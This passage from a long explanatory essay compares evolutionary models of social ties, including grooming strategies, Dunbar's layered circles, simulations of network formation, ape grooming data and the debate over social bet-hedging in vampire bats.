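Applying this rule to grooming removes the advantage of focusing. In the scarcest environment, each of the five helpers would divide five units of help in proportion to the grooming it receives. If everyone grooms all five helpers equally, each groomer receives 0.25 units. A mutant that gives all 300 of its acts to one helper provides 300 of the 6,240 acts that helper receives, so it gets 0.24 units. Each extra act for the same helper brings a smaller return, so spreading is slightly better, even though help is just as scarce. Scarcity leads to focusing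 in Takano and Ichinose's results because their helpers give nothing to anyone below a cut-off.

Some real help probably works like this. An animal can't support both sides in a fight, and one with a single spare meal may give it all to its closest companion. Other help is easier to divide. In Aubier and Kokko's simulation, the chance that a companion receives each package of food is proportional to the strength of the tie. An animal with a slightly weaker tie than its rivals gets slightly less food on average, whereas in Takano and Ichinose's model it might get nothing.

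The model also guarantees the supply of help, because helpers follow a fixed rule that rules out cheating and they lose nothing by helping. Takano and Ichinose justify this by noting that cooperation is common in humans and other primates, and that few studies had examined how grooming strategies evolve. But a helper that accepted grooming and gave nothing in return would suffer no penalty in this model. If helping reduced a helper's fitness and helpers could evolve, selection would favour such cheats, unless groomers learned to avoid them.

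Groomers never help anyone in Takano and Ichinose's model, so it also lacks the reciprocity between equals that helping depended on in Leimar and Bshary's simulation. The model may resemble low-ranking monkeys competing for the support of a few powerful ones more than it resembles friendship between individuals who take turns helping.

In this simplified model, helpers are always present and able to help, and the hundredth place adds as much to a groomer's fitness as the first. Groomers therefore have no risk to insure against, yet they evolved many weak ties when help was plentiful. This suggests that an animal may have many weak ties because each one provides help for little effort. Social bet-hedging could also explain many weak ties, so finding that animals diversify is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

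### More helpers do not make a larger group

Takano and Ichinose call M the group size and conclude that the human-like strategy evolves in large, poor groups. But the number of groomers is 100 in every simulation, so raising M adds helpers without adding anyone who competes for their help. In a real group, most new members would both give help and compete for it.

In Takano and Ichinose's model, much of the apparent effect of group size comes from having more help available per groomer. Going from 50 to 200 helpers, with five places each, raises the number of places per groomer from 2.5 to 10 because the number of groomers stays the same. If every member of a group both groomed others and offered five places, there would be five places per groomer at any group size.

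The word "poor" is also misleading, because groomers in the group it describes receive more help overall. That group has 200 helpers with five places each, or ten places per groomer. The "richer" group has 45 helpers with 15 places each, or only 6.75 per groomer. Other models define scarcity differently, for example as a shortage of food.

One part of the result would probably hold even if everyone both gave and received help. Selection should still favour meeting only some members of a large group, because meeting all of them would use up most of an individual's time. Aubier and Kokko's animals all ask for food and give it. In very large groups, they evolved to be less ready to deal with strangers, because they had to focus on a few individuals to form partnerships at all.

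### The comparison with human evolution

Takano and Ichinose suggest that the human way of investing in relationships may have evolved in groups like the one with 200 helpers and five places each. They argue that early humans lived in large groups but interacted mostly within small cliques, which fits roughly proportional investment with few new contacts. However, a figure caption in the same article contradicts this, describing the other intermediate outcome, with many new contacts, as closer to human behaviour.

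The time budget is the best-supported part of the comparison. *Social Physics* (2026) calls it a robust finding that people have limited time and attention and that their relationships compete for both. The evidence is much weaker that competition for helpers shaped how people divide their time.

Proportional investment also appears where people have no obvious need to compete for help. *Universal patterns in egocentric communication networks* (Iñiguez, Heydari and colleagues, 2023) covers 16 channels of communication, including phone calls, work emails and a forum about films. Depending on the channel, between 66 and 99 per cent of the people whose behaviour fitted the study's model favoured a few contacts, and most people's chance of contacting someone again rose roughly in proportion to past contact. This may be because people feel emotionally closer to some contacts, or because continuing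 an online conversation is easier than starting a new one. Iñiguez and colleagues note that their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

They also found that some people consistently spread their communication more evenly than others, even when most of their contacts changed. Takano and Ichinose designed their model to show which strategy each environment favours, so it doesn't explain why different strategies would persist in the same population.

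The online services that supplied most of Takano and Fukuda's data may also be a poor guide to early human relationships. Takano (2018), in *Two types of social grooming methods*, compared 13 data sets, including face-to-face contact and grooming in two groups of chacma baboons. Takano measured the trade-off between the number of ties N and their average strength m with the equation

C = Nmᵃ,

where C is an individual's total investment. At a given C, doubling the average strength of ties divides their number by 2ᵃ. On Twitter, a was 1.19, so people with ties twice as strong had 44 per cent as many of them. For face-to-face contact, a was 0.26, and the corresponding figure was 83 per cent. In one group of baboons it was 64 per cent, and in the other 52 per cent. Five of the 13 estimates of a, including the one for the second baboon group, were too imprecise to distinguish from 1, the value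 at which doubling the strength of ties halves their number.

If these estimates are right, people who meet in person give up relatively few ties for stronger ones. Takano and Ichinose's groomers face a harsher trade-off, because every act adds the same amount to a tie and uses the same share of the budget. Their model may therefore underestimate how many strong ties early humans could maintain.

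Takano also simulated how the ties in each data set might have formed, assuming proportional investment. The simulation roughly reproduced the distribution of tie strengths in 12 of the 13 data sets, including both groups of baboons. The baboon results give some support to the idea that other primates invest as people do. The exception was the data set on face-to-face contact, which is the closest of the human data sets to how early humans must have built their relationships. Takano suggests that the model's approximations may fail when a is small, so the mismatch doesn't rule out proportional investment in face-to-face relationships.

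Takano and Ichinose propose comparing more species to learn how their environments relate to their grooming strategies. Besides group size, researchers would need to know how many others each animal can help, how many compete for that help, and whether animals that groom a little less receive a little less help or none.

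## The case for a mix of strong and weak ties

Every tie in Takano and Ichinose's simulation provides the same kind of help. In real groups, a close companion may help an individual in a fight, while an acquaintance is more likely to bring news of food elsewhere. If strong and weak ties serve different needs, natural selection could favour having both.

Suppose an individual has ten units of time. An ally takes five units and an acquaintance takes one. The first ally is worth 6, and a second adds only 2. The first five acquaintances are worth 1 each, and each additional one adds 0.2 because most of their news is old. Two allies are then worth 8 and ten acquaintances 6, but one ally and five acquaintances are worth 11. The mix is best because additional ties of the same kind add less. If a second ally were worth as much as the first, two allies would be worth 12, which is more than the mix.

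Researchers often describe human relationships as Dunbar's circles, named after the psychologist Robin Dunbar. The circles hold about 5, 15, 50 and 150 people, and each contains the smaller ones. According to *Beyond Dunbar circles* (Tamarit, Sánchez and Cuesta, 2022), people spend about 40 per cent of their social time on the closest five, 20 per cent on the next ten and 40 per cent on everyone else. For someone with 150 contacts, that is about 8 per cent for each of the closest five, 2 per cent for each of the next ten and 0.3 per cent for each of the others. A network like this, with a few strong ties, more medium ones and many weak ones, is called layered. *Social Physics* notes that researchers still disagree about the exact sizes of the layers and whether they are universal.

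### A simulation with five rewards

Sutcliffe, Dunbar and Wang used the simulation in *Modelling the Evolution of Social Structure* to find out when layered networks evolve. Most runs have 300 agents. On each turn, an agent either looks for food or approaches another agent, which occasionally refuses to cooperate. Agents meet at random at first, but they remember one another and develop preferences according to one of four strategies. Favour-the-few agents prefer their strongest ties, favour-the-medium agents prefer ties of medium strength, and favour-the-weak agents prefer their weakest. Staged agents begin by favouring the few and gradually turn to weaker ties.

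Ties grow and fade by a rule from Sutcliffe and Wang's *Computational Modelling of Trust and Social Relationships* (2012). Each meeting strengthens a tie, but by less as the tie gets stronger, and ties weaken without contact. A simplified version shows how this limits the number of strong ties. Suppose n meetings produce a strength of ln n, and every tie loses 0.01 per turn. Another meeting adds about e⁻ˢ to a tie of strength s, so keeping it at that strength requires a meeting on a fraction 0.01eˢ of turns. That is 2.7 per cent at strength 1 and 20 per cent at strength 3. An agent that socialised on every turn could maintain about 37 ties of strength 1 or five of strength 3. If it spent half its turns looking for food, it could maintain only half as many.

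After 2,000 turns, five scores determine an agent's fitness:

| Score | Depends on | Effect on fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | Average tie strength, adjusted for attention from others | Raises it |
| Alliances | Average tie strength, adjusted for the number of ties | Raises it |
| Food | Turns spent looking for food | Raises it |
| Risk | Number of social interactions, since allies may ask for help in a fight | Lowers it |
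| Stress | Number of ties, with more ties meaning less stress | Lowers it |

Sutcliffe and colleagues ranked the agents on each score, gave each rank a weight from 1 to 5 and combined the weighted ranks. Their printed formula appears to swap the symbols for food and risk, but their descriptions make the intended effects clear. The least fit fifth of the population then died, and copies of agents from the fittest fifth replaced them. The copies inherited a strategy but no relationships. Each run lasted 50 generations, and the researchers tried all 3,125 combinations of weights.

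### Which networks evolved

The results fell into four groups. The table gives the average number of ties per agent, with strong, medium and weak referring to thirds of the range of tie strength:

| Network | Share of runs (per cent) | Strong ties | Medium ties | Weak ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small core | 80 | 1.0 | 6.9 | 105 |
| No layers | 14 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 121 |
| Large core | 5 | 7.9 | 20.8 | 134 |
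| Human-sized layers | 1 | 5.4 | 16.0 | 126 |

Only 29 runs produced layers of roughly human size. In these runs, alliances had an average weight of 4.2 and wellbeing 3.7, while food and risk had weights below 2. Networks without layers evolved where risk had a high weight (4.3 on average) and alliances and wellbeing had low weights.

The figure of 1 per cent describes how rarely the model matched human numbers. The small-core networks also had few strong ties, more medium ones and many weak ones, so in the looser sense 86 per cent of runs produced layered networks. Even the best match was rough, since people have about ten ties in the middle layer and these agents had 16. (The article's text gives 9, but only 16 fits the reported total of 147 ties.)

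The result also depended on the starting population. When agents began with random preferences, from strong favouritism to none, 39 per cent of runs produced human-sized layers. Sutcliffe and colleagues suggest that favour-the-medium and favour-the-weak agents compete more effectively when they are present as separate strategies from the start. Neither percentage estimates how often layered networks should evolve in nature, because some combinations of rewards are more common there than others.

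In further simulations, the time spent looking for food and the tendency to refuse others could evolve too. Where conditions favoured networks without layers, favour-the-medium agents made up about 274 of the 300 survivors. Under the other three sets of conditions, favour-the-few and staged agents replaced nearly everyone else and ended up about equally common. These two strategies also took over within 10 to 20 generations when they started at 1 per cent in populations of 200 that consisted almost entirely of favour-the-weak agents.

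The same strategies therefore produced networks with one, five or eight strong ties. The difference came largely from how much time agents had to spend on one another. They spent about half their turns looking for food in populations with a small core, a quarter in those with human-sized layers and 15 per cent in those with a large core. Many of their weak ties were probably by-products, because agents meet at random at first and even those that favour a few partners sometimes approach someone else. The simulation shows that favouring strong ties can produce a layered network, but it doesn't show that selection favoured the weak ties for the benefits they bring.

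Weak ties had a clearer purpose in an earlier version from 2012. It had only two rewards, wellbeing and food, and more ties increased the food reward because acquaintances might share information. Agents that preferred weak or medium ties took over when food counted for much more than wellbeing. When the two counted equally, favour-the-few and staged agents won, but they had only about one strong tie each. When wellbeing counted five times as much as food, 78 per cent of runs produced human-sized layers. In this version, too, networks became layered mainly when close relationships brought large rewards.

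Human-sized layers also required harsh selection. Only one run produced them when the least fit 10 per cent died in each generation, and none did at 5 per cent. Sutcliffe and colleagues conclude that high mortality is an important precondition. But if these runs also lasted 50 generations, deaths would have replaced the population only two and a half times at 5 per cent, compared with ten times at 20 per cent, so evolution may not have had enough time. The model also can't test whether weak ties are useful as insurance, because agents die only at the end of a generation and no agent ever has to manage without a friend who has died.

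### What a stronger tie costs

A mix of ties may also be worthwhile because some ways of keeping in touch suit close relationships and others suit weak ones. In Takano's relation C = Nmᵃ, the exponent a determines how many more ties (N) an individual can maintain by lowering the ties' average strength (m). Takano measured a tie's strength as the number of days on which one individual contacted or groomed the other.

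For a given total investment C, halving the average strength multiplies the affordable number of ties by 4 when a is 2, but only by about 1.4 when a is 0.5. Multiplying the number of ties by their average strength gives the total strength of the network:

Nm = Cm¹⁻ᵃ.

Suppose an individual has ten ties with an average strength of 4, for a total of 40, and halves the average strength to 2:

| a | Affordable ties | Total strength |
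|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 | 28 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 |

If an individual benefits in proportion to the total strength of its ties, it should diversify when a is above 1 and focus when a is below 1. Someone with access to both kinds of communication could use each where it works best, with long visits for a few close friends and short messages for many acquaintances. This would produce a mix of strong and weak ties even if all ties provided the same benefit.

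Takano calls methods with *a* below 1 elaborate and those with *a* above 1 lightweight. Elaborate methods take more time and effort but are better at building close relationships. The highest of the 13 estimates of *a* was 1.56, for messages on users' walls in an online service called 755. Halving the average strength of ties would allow nearly three times as many through wall messages, but only 20 per cent more through face-to-face contact. Takano suggests that people use elaborate methods to win cooperation and lightweight ones to obtain information.

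The choice of technology isn't the whole explanation, however. For text messages, a was 1.24 among students in a dormitory and 0.88 in a community of families and friends. Who people write to may matter as much as how easy it is to write. Like the phone records discussed earlier, these data compare different people, not the same person over time.

The value of a was also related mainly to the number of very weak ties, such as contacts on a single day, and had no clear connection with the relative sizes of the closer circles. This suggests that easy communication adds acquaintances without much changing the circle of close friends.

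### Layers without a strategy

Limited cognitive resources can produce layers in personal networks even if individuals have no preference for them. Tamarit, Cuesta and colleagues (2018) derived this result in *Cognitive resource allocation determines the organization of personal networks* using the maximum entropy principle from physics. They treated every arrangement that fits the known limits as equally likely and calculated what is typical.

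A small example shows how this works. Suppose someone has four friends and six units of time, and every friendship takes one, two or three units. Either two friendships take one unit and two take two, or three take one unit and the last takes three. There are six ways to assign the four friends to the first arrangement and four ways to assign them to the second. Averaging over all ten gives 2.4 weak friendships, 1.2 medium ones and 0.4 strong ones. The same calculation for larger budgets gives:

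| Units of time | Possible arrangements | Weak ties | Medium ties | Strong ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 19 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

When people have little time for each friend, their ties are typically layered, with many weak ties and a few strong ones, because more arrangements fit that pattern. When they have plenty of time for each friend, the layers are inverted, with more strong ties than weak ones. Tamarit and colleagues predicted inverted layers in small communities, where people have few others to spend time with. They tested the model on five communities and found both patterns.

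The later version in *Beyond Dunbar circles* replaces separate layers with a smooth curve. Let t be a partner's distance from the individual, running from 0 for the largest possible investment to 1 for the smallest. The fraction of partners within distance t is

χ(t) = (e^(ηt) − 1)/(e^η − 1).

η describes how unequal the investments are. Setting t to one half shows that a fraction 1/(1 + e^(η/2)) of partners receive more than the midpoint between the smallest and largest investments. This fraction is about half when η is close to 0, 12 per cent when η is 4 and 5 per cent when η is 6. When η is negative, the fraction is more than half, so the layers are inverted.

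Tamarit and colleagues calculated that η should be about 6 in people, based on four circles, each three times the size of the one before. Data on phone calls, face-to-face contacts and Facebook messages supported this prediction. The equations don't include fitness, inheritance or selection, so a network that fits the curve is not in itself evidence of an evolved strategy.

### Grooming among chimpanzees and bonobos

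In *Chimpanzees organize their social relationships like humans*, Escribano, Doldán-Martelli and colleagues (2022) later fitted the same curve to grooming in four groups of chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. The most common values of η were around 4, but individuals differed widely. Kit, in a small group, had an η of 0.14 and groomed several companions a lot. Genny, in a larger group, had an η of 10.3 and gave most of her grooming to her baby, some to an older daughter and very little to many others.

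van Leeuwen, Escribano and colleagues (2025), in *The physics of sociality*, extended the comparison to 143 chimpanzees in nine groups and 141 bonobos in 15. The apes lived in European zoos and in sanctuaries in Zambia and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The researchers included only apes that had groomed at least five others. They estimated η for each ape by solving

(largest − average)/(largest − smallest) = e^η/(e^η − 1) − 1/η,

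where the left side refers to the amounts of grooming that an ape gives its partners. For example, an ape that grooms five partners 41, 11, 6, 1 and 1 times has an average of 12, so the left side is 0.725 and η is about 3.1.

The average η was similar to that found in people. Most apes groomed a few companions a lot and more of them a little, though a few apes had inverted layers. Chimpanzees generally had higher values than bonobos, so bonobos spread their grooming more evenly. However, chimpanzees also tended to have more grooming partners, and species made only a small difference to the predictions for individual apes once the researchers accounted for the other variables.

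The number of grooming partners had the strongest effect. Apes with more partners, and those in larger groups, had higher values of η. Van Leeuwen and colleagues point out that an ape could respond to a large group by grooming everyone equally, but these apes did not.

Some of the effect may come from how η is calculated. An ape with more partners is more likely to have one it grooms exceptionally often, and a higher maximum raises η. Suppose every ape's grooming amounts came from the same exponential distribution, in which small amounts are common and large ones rare. Then η, calculated from the expected largest and smallest amounts, would be about 1.4 with five partners and 3.2 with 20, even though the apes treated each partner according to the same rule.

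Chimpanzees also became more selective with age, according to Utrecht University's *Chimpanzees and bonobos have “circles of friends”, just like us*. Older chimpanzees had fewer partners, but their η was lower, so they divided their grooming more evenly among those partners. Bonobos showed no clear change of this kind.

The study includes the same four groups as the earlier one, observed in overlapping years, so it isn't a fully independent confirmation for chimpanzees. Van Leeuwen and colleagues also caution that grooming may follow a different pattern in wild apes, which tend to live in larger groups than those in the sample.

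### What selection could still explain

van Leeuwen and colleagues attribute the similarity between apes and people to the shared problem of dividing a limited resource. This explanation leaves room for natural selection, because the maximum-entropy model takes the budget and the number of ties as given. In the example with four friends, six units of time produce layers and ten produce inverted ones. Selection could affect how much time animals spend socialising, as it did in the simulation by Sutcliffe and colleagues, or how readily they form new ties. Layers would then follow even if no gene made an animal prefer a particular mix.

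The curve also predicts how many partners will receive a lot of grooming, but not which ones. It would fit Genny's behaviour equally well if her favourite were a companion chosen at random instead of her baby. Selection can explain why it was her baby, since feeding, protecting and grooming offspring directly affects how many survive.

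## Why an unstable social world can favour fewer partners

Having many ties partly protects an animal against the loss of any one, but the animal has to survive while it builds them. Aubier and Kokko found that this can reverse the prediction of social bet-hedging. In their simulation, the less individuals could rely on their partners, the more selection favoured focusing on fewer of them.

Hartman and colleagues found the opposite in their simulated bats. Both models draw on vampire bat biology, and much of their disagreement is about what happens to the young.

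### Learning whom to ask

In Aubier and Kokko's model, individuals live in groups of 500. At each time step everyone searches for food, and in the most stable version one in ten fails. Those who succeed each divide one unit of food into 100 packages and reserve each package for a particular individual. Those who fail each make 100 requests and choose whom to ask. Nobody knows beforehand who will be hungry or who has reserved food for whom. A donor hands over a package only if the individual it is reserved for asks that donor, so many requests fail and many packages go to waste.

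Individuals inherit both a readiness to ask strangers for food and a readiness to feed them. Strangers here are permanent members of the same group with whom the individual has no history. Low values of these two traits lead to focusing, and high values lead to diversifying.

Each individual starts with a guess about how strong its tie to a stranger is, and a higher trait value means a higher guess. It then revises the guess by Bayesian updating, which combines a prior belief with new evidence. Two individuals learn about each other only when one is hungry and the other has food to give. If one search in ten fails, this happens to any given pair on at most 18 per cent of time steps. A partner that has nothing to give does not damage the relationship.

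Individuals divide their requests, like their packages, in proportion to these estimates. According to the formula Aubier and Kokko use for the quality of a tie, the weight of a stranger is the square of the trait, so a group of 500 contains a lot of competition for a young individual's attention. The table shows how an individual with one partner and 498 strangers would divide its requests:

| Strength of its only tie | Requests to the partner if the asking trait is 0.02 (per cent) | Requests to the partner if the asking trait is 0.05 (per cent) |
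|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 14 |
| 1 | 83 | 45 |

A newborn with no ties treats everyone alike, whatever its traits. Its traits start to matter once somebody helps it. Suppose its first tie has reached a strength of 0.2, and this partner has reserved 30 packages for it. A focuser with a trait of 0.02 makes 50 requests to the partner and receives all 30 packages. A diversifier with a trait of 0.05 makes only 14 and receives 14 packages. Its other 86 requests go to strangers, who keep most of their food for established partners. If each stranger spreads ten packages over 490 individuals, those 86 requests bring in fewer than two more packages. Under the model's mortality formula, the focuser then has a 9 per cent risk of starving and the diversifier a 19 per cent risk.

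When an individual dies, a randomly chosen survivor produces one offspring, which inherits its parent's traits with small mutations. Strategies therefore differ in success only through their effect on survival.

### Four sources of uncertainty

Aubier and Kokko made partners less reliable in four ways:

| Source | What happens | Chance at each time step (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Erased memories | Two individuals forget their shared history and become strangers | 0 to 5 |
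| Random death | An individual dies however well fed it is | 0 to 0.5 |
| Failed foraging | An individual finds no food | 10 to 50 |
| Unavailable helpers | An individual that has found food cannot give any away | 0 to 50 |

They ran each set of conditions 30 times, for 5 million time steps. Increasing any of the four lowered both traits, the opposite of what they had expected. The result held when they changed the group size, the number of requests and donations, the strength of the initial beliefs and the shape of the mortality curve.

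Aubier and Kokko acknowledge that erased memories are the least realistic of the four. They included forgetting because it makes relationships less reliable without directly killing anyone. It still shortens lives indirectly, since an individual that has lost a tie may go hungry while it builds another. At the highest rate of forgetting tested, a tie lasts 20 time steps on average, so an individual that fails to find food on one step in ten would need the tie only about twice before losing it.

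Individuals that focus in this model can still have several partners. Aubier and Kokko count two individuals as partners if they are more than ten times as likely to interact with each other as with a stranger. In an example with groups of 50 and a stable environment, individuals with both traits at 0.02 had about three partners each, while those with both at 0.05 had about seven.

### Following a single mutant

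To find out why uncertainty favoured focusing, Aubier and Kokko gave everyone in a population a value of 0.035 for both traits, except for one mutant with a value of 0.02 or 0.05 for one of the traits. They tracked how the mutant's relationships and its chance of surviving a failed search for food changed as it aged.

Mutants with a high value eventually had more partners, with weaker ties to each, but early in life they had fewer partners than focusers. Focusers formed their first ties faster because they kept going back to individuals who had already helped them, and they also made more use of those ties. So focusers survived better than diversifiers when young but worse when old.

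This pattern appeared in both safe and dangerous environments. Danger changed how many individuals were young. Aubier and Kokko calculated what share of the population was at an age when a value of 0.02 was better than one of 0.05:

| Trait | No random death (per cent) | 0.5 per cent risk of random death (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking strangers | 14 | 27 |
| Giving to strangers | 27 | 52 |

Random death roughly doubled the share of individuals who would benefit from focusing, but 73 per cent were still at an age when asking strangers more often was better. Selection does not depend only on how many individuals benefit, because every individual has to get through youth and only some reach old age. A young individual that starves also loses all the offspring it might have had later.

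The mortality formula helps to explain why a small risk of random death matters so much. The next table gives the average number of time steps an individual would survive if it failed to find food one time in ten and always received the same amount of help:

| Help after each failure (units) | No random death | 0.5 per cent risk of random death |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 24 |
| 0.4 | 171 | 92 |
| 0.8 | 1,229 | 172 |

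Increasing the help from 0.4 to 0.8 units makes life seven times as long without random death, but less than twice as long with it. The first 0.4 units still nearly quadruple the length of life when death can strike at random. In a dangerous environment, then, an individual gains a lot from quickly getting a few reliable donors and much less from improving a network that is already good.

### Antagonistic pleiotropy

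Antagonistic pleiotropy occurs when one gene has several effects, some beneficial and others harmful. Biologists use it to explain ageing. A gene that helps the young can spread even if it harms the old, because fewer individuals live long enough to suffer the harm. Aubier and Kokko apply the same idea to friendship. A gene that makes an animal more willing to deal with strangers harms it in youth and helps it in old age.

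A simple example shows how the balance can tip. Suppose 60 per cent of focusers survive youth, but only 50 per cent of diversifiers do. Adult focusers have a 0.4 per cent risk of starving at each time step, and adult diversifiers a 0.3 per cent risk. Random death adds the same amount to both. The average number of adult time steps per newborn is then:

| Risk of random death (per cent) | Focuser | Diversifier |
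|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 167 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 67 | 63 |

Adult diversifiers are always less likely to starve than adult focusers. But once the risk of random death exceeds 0.2 per cent, focusers have longer adult lives on average, when the average includes those who never reach adulthood. Random deaths during youth would reduce both columns by the same proportion if youth lasts equally long for focusers and diversifiers.

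This reasoning depends on what stops the population from growing. The biologist George Williams argued in 1957 that higher adult mortality should lead to faster ageing, but later analyses found that it can also lead to slower ageing (Day and Abrams, *Density Dependence, Senescence, and Williams’ Hypothesis*). In *Extrinsic mortality and senescence*, de Vries, Galipaud and Kokko (2023) set out when each result applies.

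They compare imaginary bats and mice that produce five young at each breeding attempt. Sixty per cent of the bats survive to their first attempt, and 60 per cent of those survive to a second. For the mice, both figures are 20 per cent. Breeding twice instead of once raises a bat's expected number of offspring from 3 to 4.8 and a mouse's from 1 to 1.2. But if nothing limits their numbers, it raises the growth rate by 17 per cent in both species. The bat population grows three times as fast as the mouse population, so a bat's later offspring make up a smaller share of their population, which cancels out the bats' larger gain in offspring.

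Limits on population growth upset this balance. De Vries and colleagues simulated ten kinds of limit and found that danger favours a fast life, with more effort in early reproduction, when crowding reduces the number of young or their chance of joining the population. When crowding kills older individuals instead, danger favours a slow life. In Aubier and Kokko's model, a newborn can join only when somebody dies, so crowding affects only recruitment, which is the kind of limit under which Williams's argument works. If crowding mainly killed established adults, an unstable social world might not favour focusing, even if diversifying were still hard on the young.

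### Why it is misleading to study only survivors

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions only from those who lasted long enough to be counted. Aubier and Kokko suggest that this bias makes social bet-hedging seem more obviously right than it is. When people think about an unstable social world, they tend to imagine a friend dying and wish they had more friends. They are less likely to imagine dying first and getting nothing from the time they spent on a wider circle.

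The same bias affects fieldwork. If researchers compared only the adults in a population like the one in the example above, with a 0.5 per cent risk of random death, they would find that diversifiers starved less often and might conclude that selection favoured diversifying. But for every 100 newborns of each kind, ten more diversifiers than focusers would have died before the study began. The bias is worst where selection is strongest, because more individuals die before they can be studied.

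Carter and colleagues' experiment on removing key donors has this limitation, since all 14 females were adults. Their finding that extra partners help when a key donor is missing agrees with what Aubier and Kokko found for established adults. The experiment doesn't show whether building a wide network put those bats at risk when they were young.

### The reply

Hartman and colleagues argue that the contradiction between the two models is "at least partially semantic". They point out that the strategies Aubier and Kokko call focused were the ones that succeeded in forming new relationships early in life. In their view, the failed strategies were too diversified, while the successful ones had the right balance between old and new partners. In an earlier version of the preprint, Hartman and Carter wrote that a strategy so focused that it formed no ties beyond the mother "would clearly fail".

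Hartman and colleagues also doubt that real vampire bats face such a dangerous youth. Mothers stay with their young and help feed them well into adulthood. Young bats can use grooming to test possible partners before either gives up any food, and they can take over some of their mothers' relationships. According to Hartman and colleagues, nobody has observed in vampire bats the kind of antagonistic pleiotropy that Aubier and Kokko describe.

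The two models differ partly in what they mean by diversifying. Aubier and Kokko measure it by an individual's readiness to deal with strangers in a group of 500, while Hartman and colleagues measure it by how evenly a bat divides its grooming among the few companions in its roost. An individual with three partners counts as a focuser in the first model, but a bat that divides its grooming equally among four counts as a diversifier in the second. We therefore can't tell from the labels whether the two models favour different numbers of partners.

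But the models also differ in the direction of change, however the strategies are labelled. As partners became less reliable, the best strategy became more focused in one model and more diversified in the other. Calling the losing strategies too diversified does little to explain this, because Aubier and Kokko's traits could evolve in tiny steps, so selection could produce a suitable balance in every environment. We still need to explain why that balance involved less contact with strangers when the environment was more uncertain.

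The biological objections are stronger, although Aubier and Kokko had already tested part of them. In additional simulations, they gave newborns strong ties to their mothers, their sisters or their mothers' partners. Uncertainty still favoured focusing on fewer partners in most cases. The main exception was when memories were erased. Newborns with one of these ties survived better if they relied on it than if they directed their requests to strangers.

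A strong tie to its mother still gives a newborn less security than a long period of maternal care. In Hartman and colleagues' model, a nursing mother can give up to 11 per cent of her body weight in a day, more than five times the limit for other donors, and young bats ask for food before adults do. In Aubier and Kokko's model, by contrast, newborns compete for food from the first time step, even when they start with a tie to their mothers.

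Grooming is an even bigger difference, because Aubier and Kokko left it out. Their individuals can form ties only by requesting and donating food, and each request to a stranger takes the place of a request to an established partner. A hungry bat in Hartman and colleagues' model asks everyone in its roost, so it can groom new companions and still ask old ones for food. A bat that groomed the same eight companions equally every day would bring all eight ties to their maximum after 160 days, about halfway through the ten months when its mother provides milk. In practice, this would take longer because companions come and go.

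Each model's assumption about youth thus favours its own result. Aubier and Kokko make it hard to get to know strangers at the age when a mistake is most likely to be fatal. Hartman and colleagues make it easy and add a mother who provides food. Their young bats still fail to find blood much more often than adults do, but they can build a wide network before they depend on it.

In both models, established adults benefit from diversifying when their partners are unreliable. The models differ on whether the young lose enough by diversifying to outweigh this benefit. Nobody has observed such a loss in wild bats, but this is weak evidence against it, because researchers would have to record the deaths of young animals that had barely begun to form relationships. The evidence for maternal care and for grooming that takes little effort is more useful, because it makes Hartman and colleagues' assumptions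 more realistic for vampire bats. Aubier and Kokko's result may apply better to species whose young must find partners without much help from a parent.

### A simulation to test the explanations

A decisive simulation would combine the two models and change one assumption at a time. Aubier and Kokko have published their code, so researchers could start with their model and make these changes:

| Change | What it would test |
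|---|---|
| Mothers feed their young for a set period | Whether protection in youth removes the advantage of focusing |
| Individuals groom daily without using up requests for food | Whether cheap contact with strangers removes it |
| Partners become less reliable, but lives stay the same length | Whether short lives explain the result |
| Crowding kills adults instead of limiting recruitment | Whether the result depends on how the population is limited |
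| Individuals can become more or less open to strangers with age | Whether one strategy for life is part of the problem |

Hartman and colleagues would be right about why the models disagree if uncertainty began to favour diversifying once the young had both maternal care and grooming. If it still favoured focusing, the most likely explanation would be that roost switching also introduces bats to new partners. In Aubier and Kokko's model, individuals can reach all 499 others from the start, so uncertainty never gives them access to new partners.

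The third change matters because all four of Aubier and Kokko's sources of uncertainty shorten lives. Researchers could make helpers unavailable more often while reducing the risk of starvation just enough to keep the age distribution the same. If focusing still became more common, early death could not fully explain the increase. A similar adjustment would be useful in Hartman and colleagues' model, where predators can kill an individual as well as its partners. They report that neither population density nor the survival of whole populations clearly accounted for which strategies did well, but they did not hold the bats' age distribution constant.

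Strategies could change with age if each individual inherited one value of a trait for youth, another for adulthood and an age at which to switch. Aubier and Kokko suggest that the best strategy might be to focus at first and diversify later, but they doubt that this would entirely solve the problem. An adult that starts to diversify has only the narrow network it built when young, and no animal knows how long it will live. Before switching, an animal may die without having needed a wider network, or it may lose its few partners when it needs one.

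Individuals could also respond to their circumstances instead of their age. A rule such as "look for new partners when fewer than three are left" would let a young animal focus and an older one replace its losses. Aubier and Kokko interpret the behaviour of macaques that widened their social circles after a hurricane as a flexible response of this kind, and say that their model of permanent uncertainty does not cover it. Hartman and colleagues point out that older animals focus more in several species, the reverse of the suggested order. Both patterns could hold if animals focus while forming their first ties, then diversify, and later stop adding partners because they have enough.

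### Following animals from birth

Field researchers would need to follow animals from birth and record every death, including those of the very young. They would also need to measure how each animal divided its social time, which is harder than counting its companions. As Hartman and colleagues explain, a diversifier with few animals around it may groom most of them and still have fewer partners than a focuser in a larger group. Researchers would therefore have to record which companions were available and which animal started each interaction.

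Long records of this kind are rare, but partial ones exist. *Environment dependent benefits of sociality in Soay sheep* uses 37 years of data on which sheep spent time together, and links survival to both the number and strength of an animal's associations. The data cover enough time to compare good years with bad ones. However, two sheep may be together because one sought out the other or because both were looking for grass, so records of association alone can't identify a strategy.

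The most useful comparison would be between young animals that had the same opportunities and spent the same total time socialising, but divided it differently among partners. Aubier and Kokko's explanation predicts that the more focused animals are more likely to reach adulthood, and that the advantage later reverses among the survivors. Hartman and colleagues' account predicts little or no early advantage for focusers in a species with long maternal care and cheap grooming. Researchers would need to follow nearly 400 young animals of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as big as the one in the earlier example, where 60 per cent of focusers and 50 per cent of diversifiers survive youth. Captive groups are usually much smaller, but they would let researchers control which partners each animal could meet and measure how quickly its first ties began to provide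 food.

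## What scarcity and the number of available partners change

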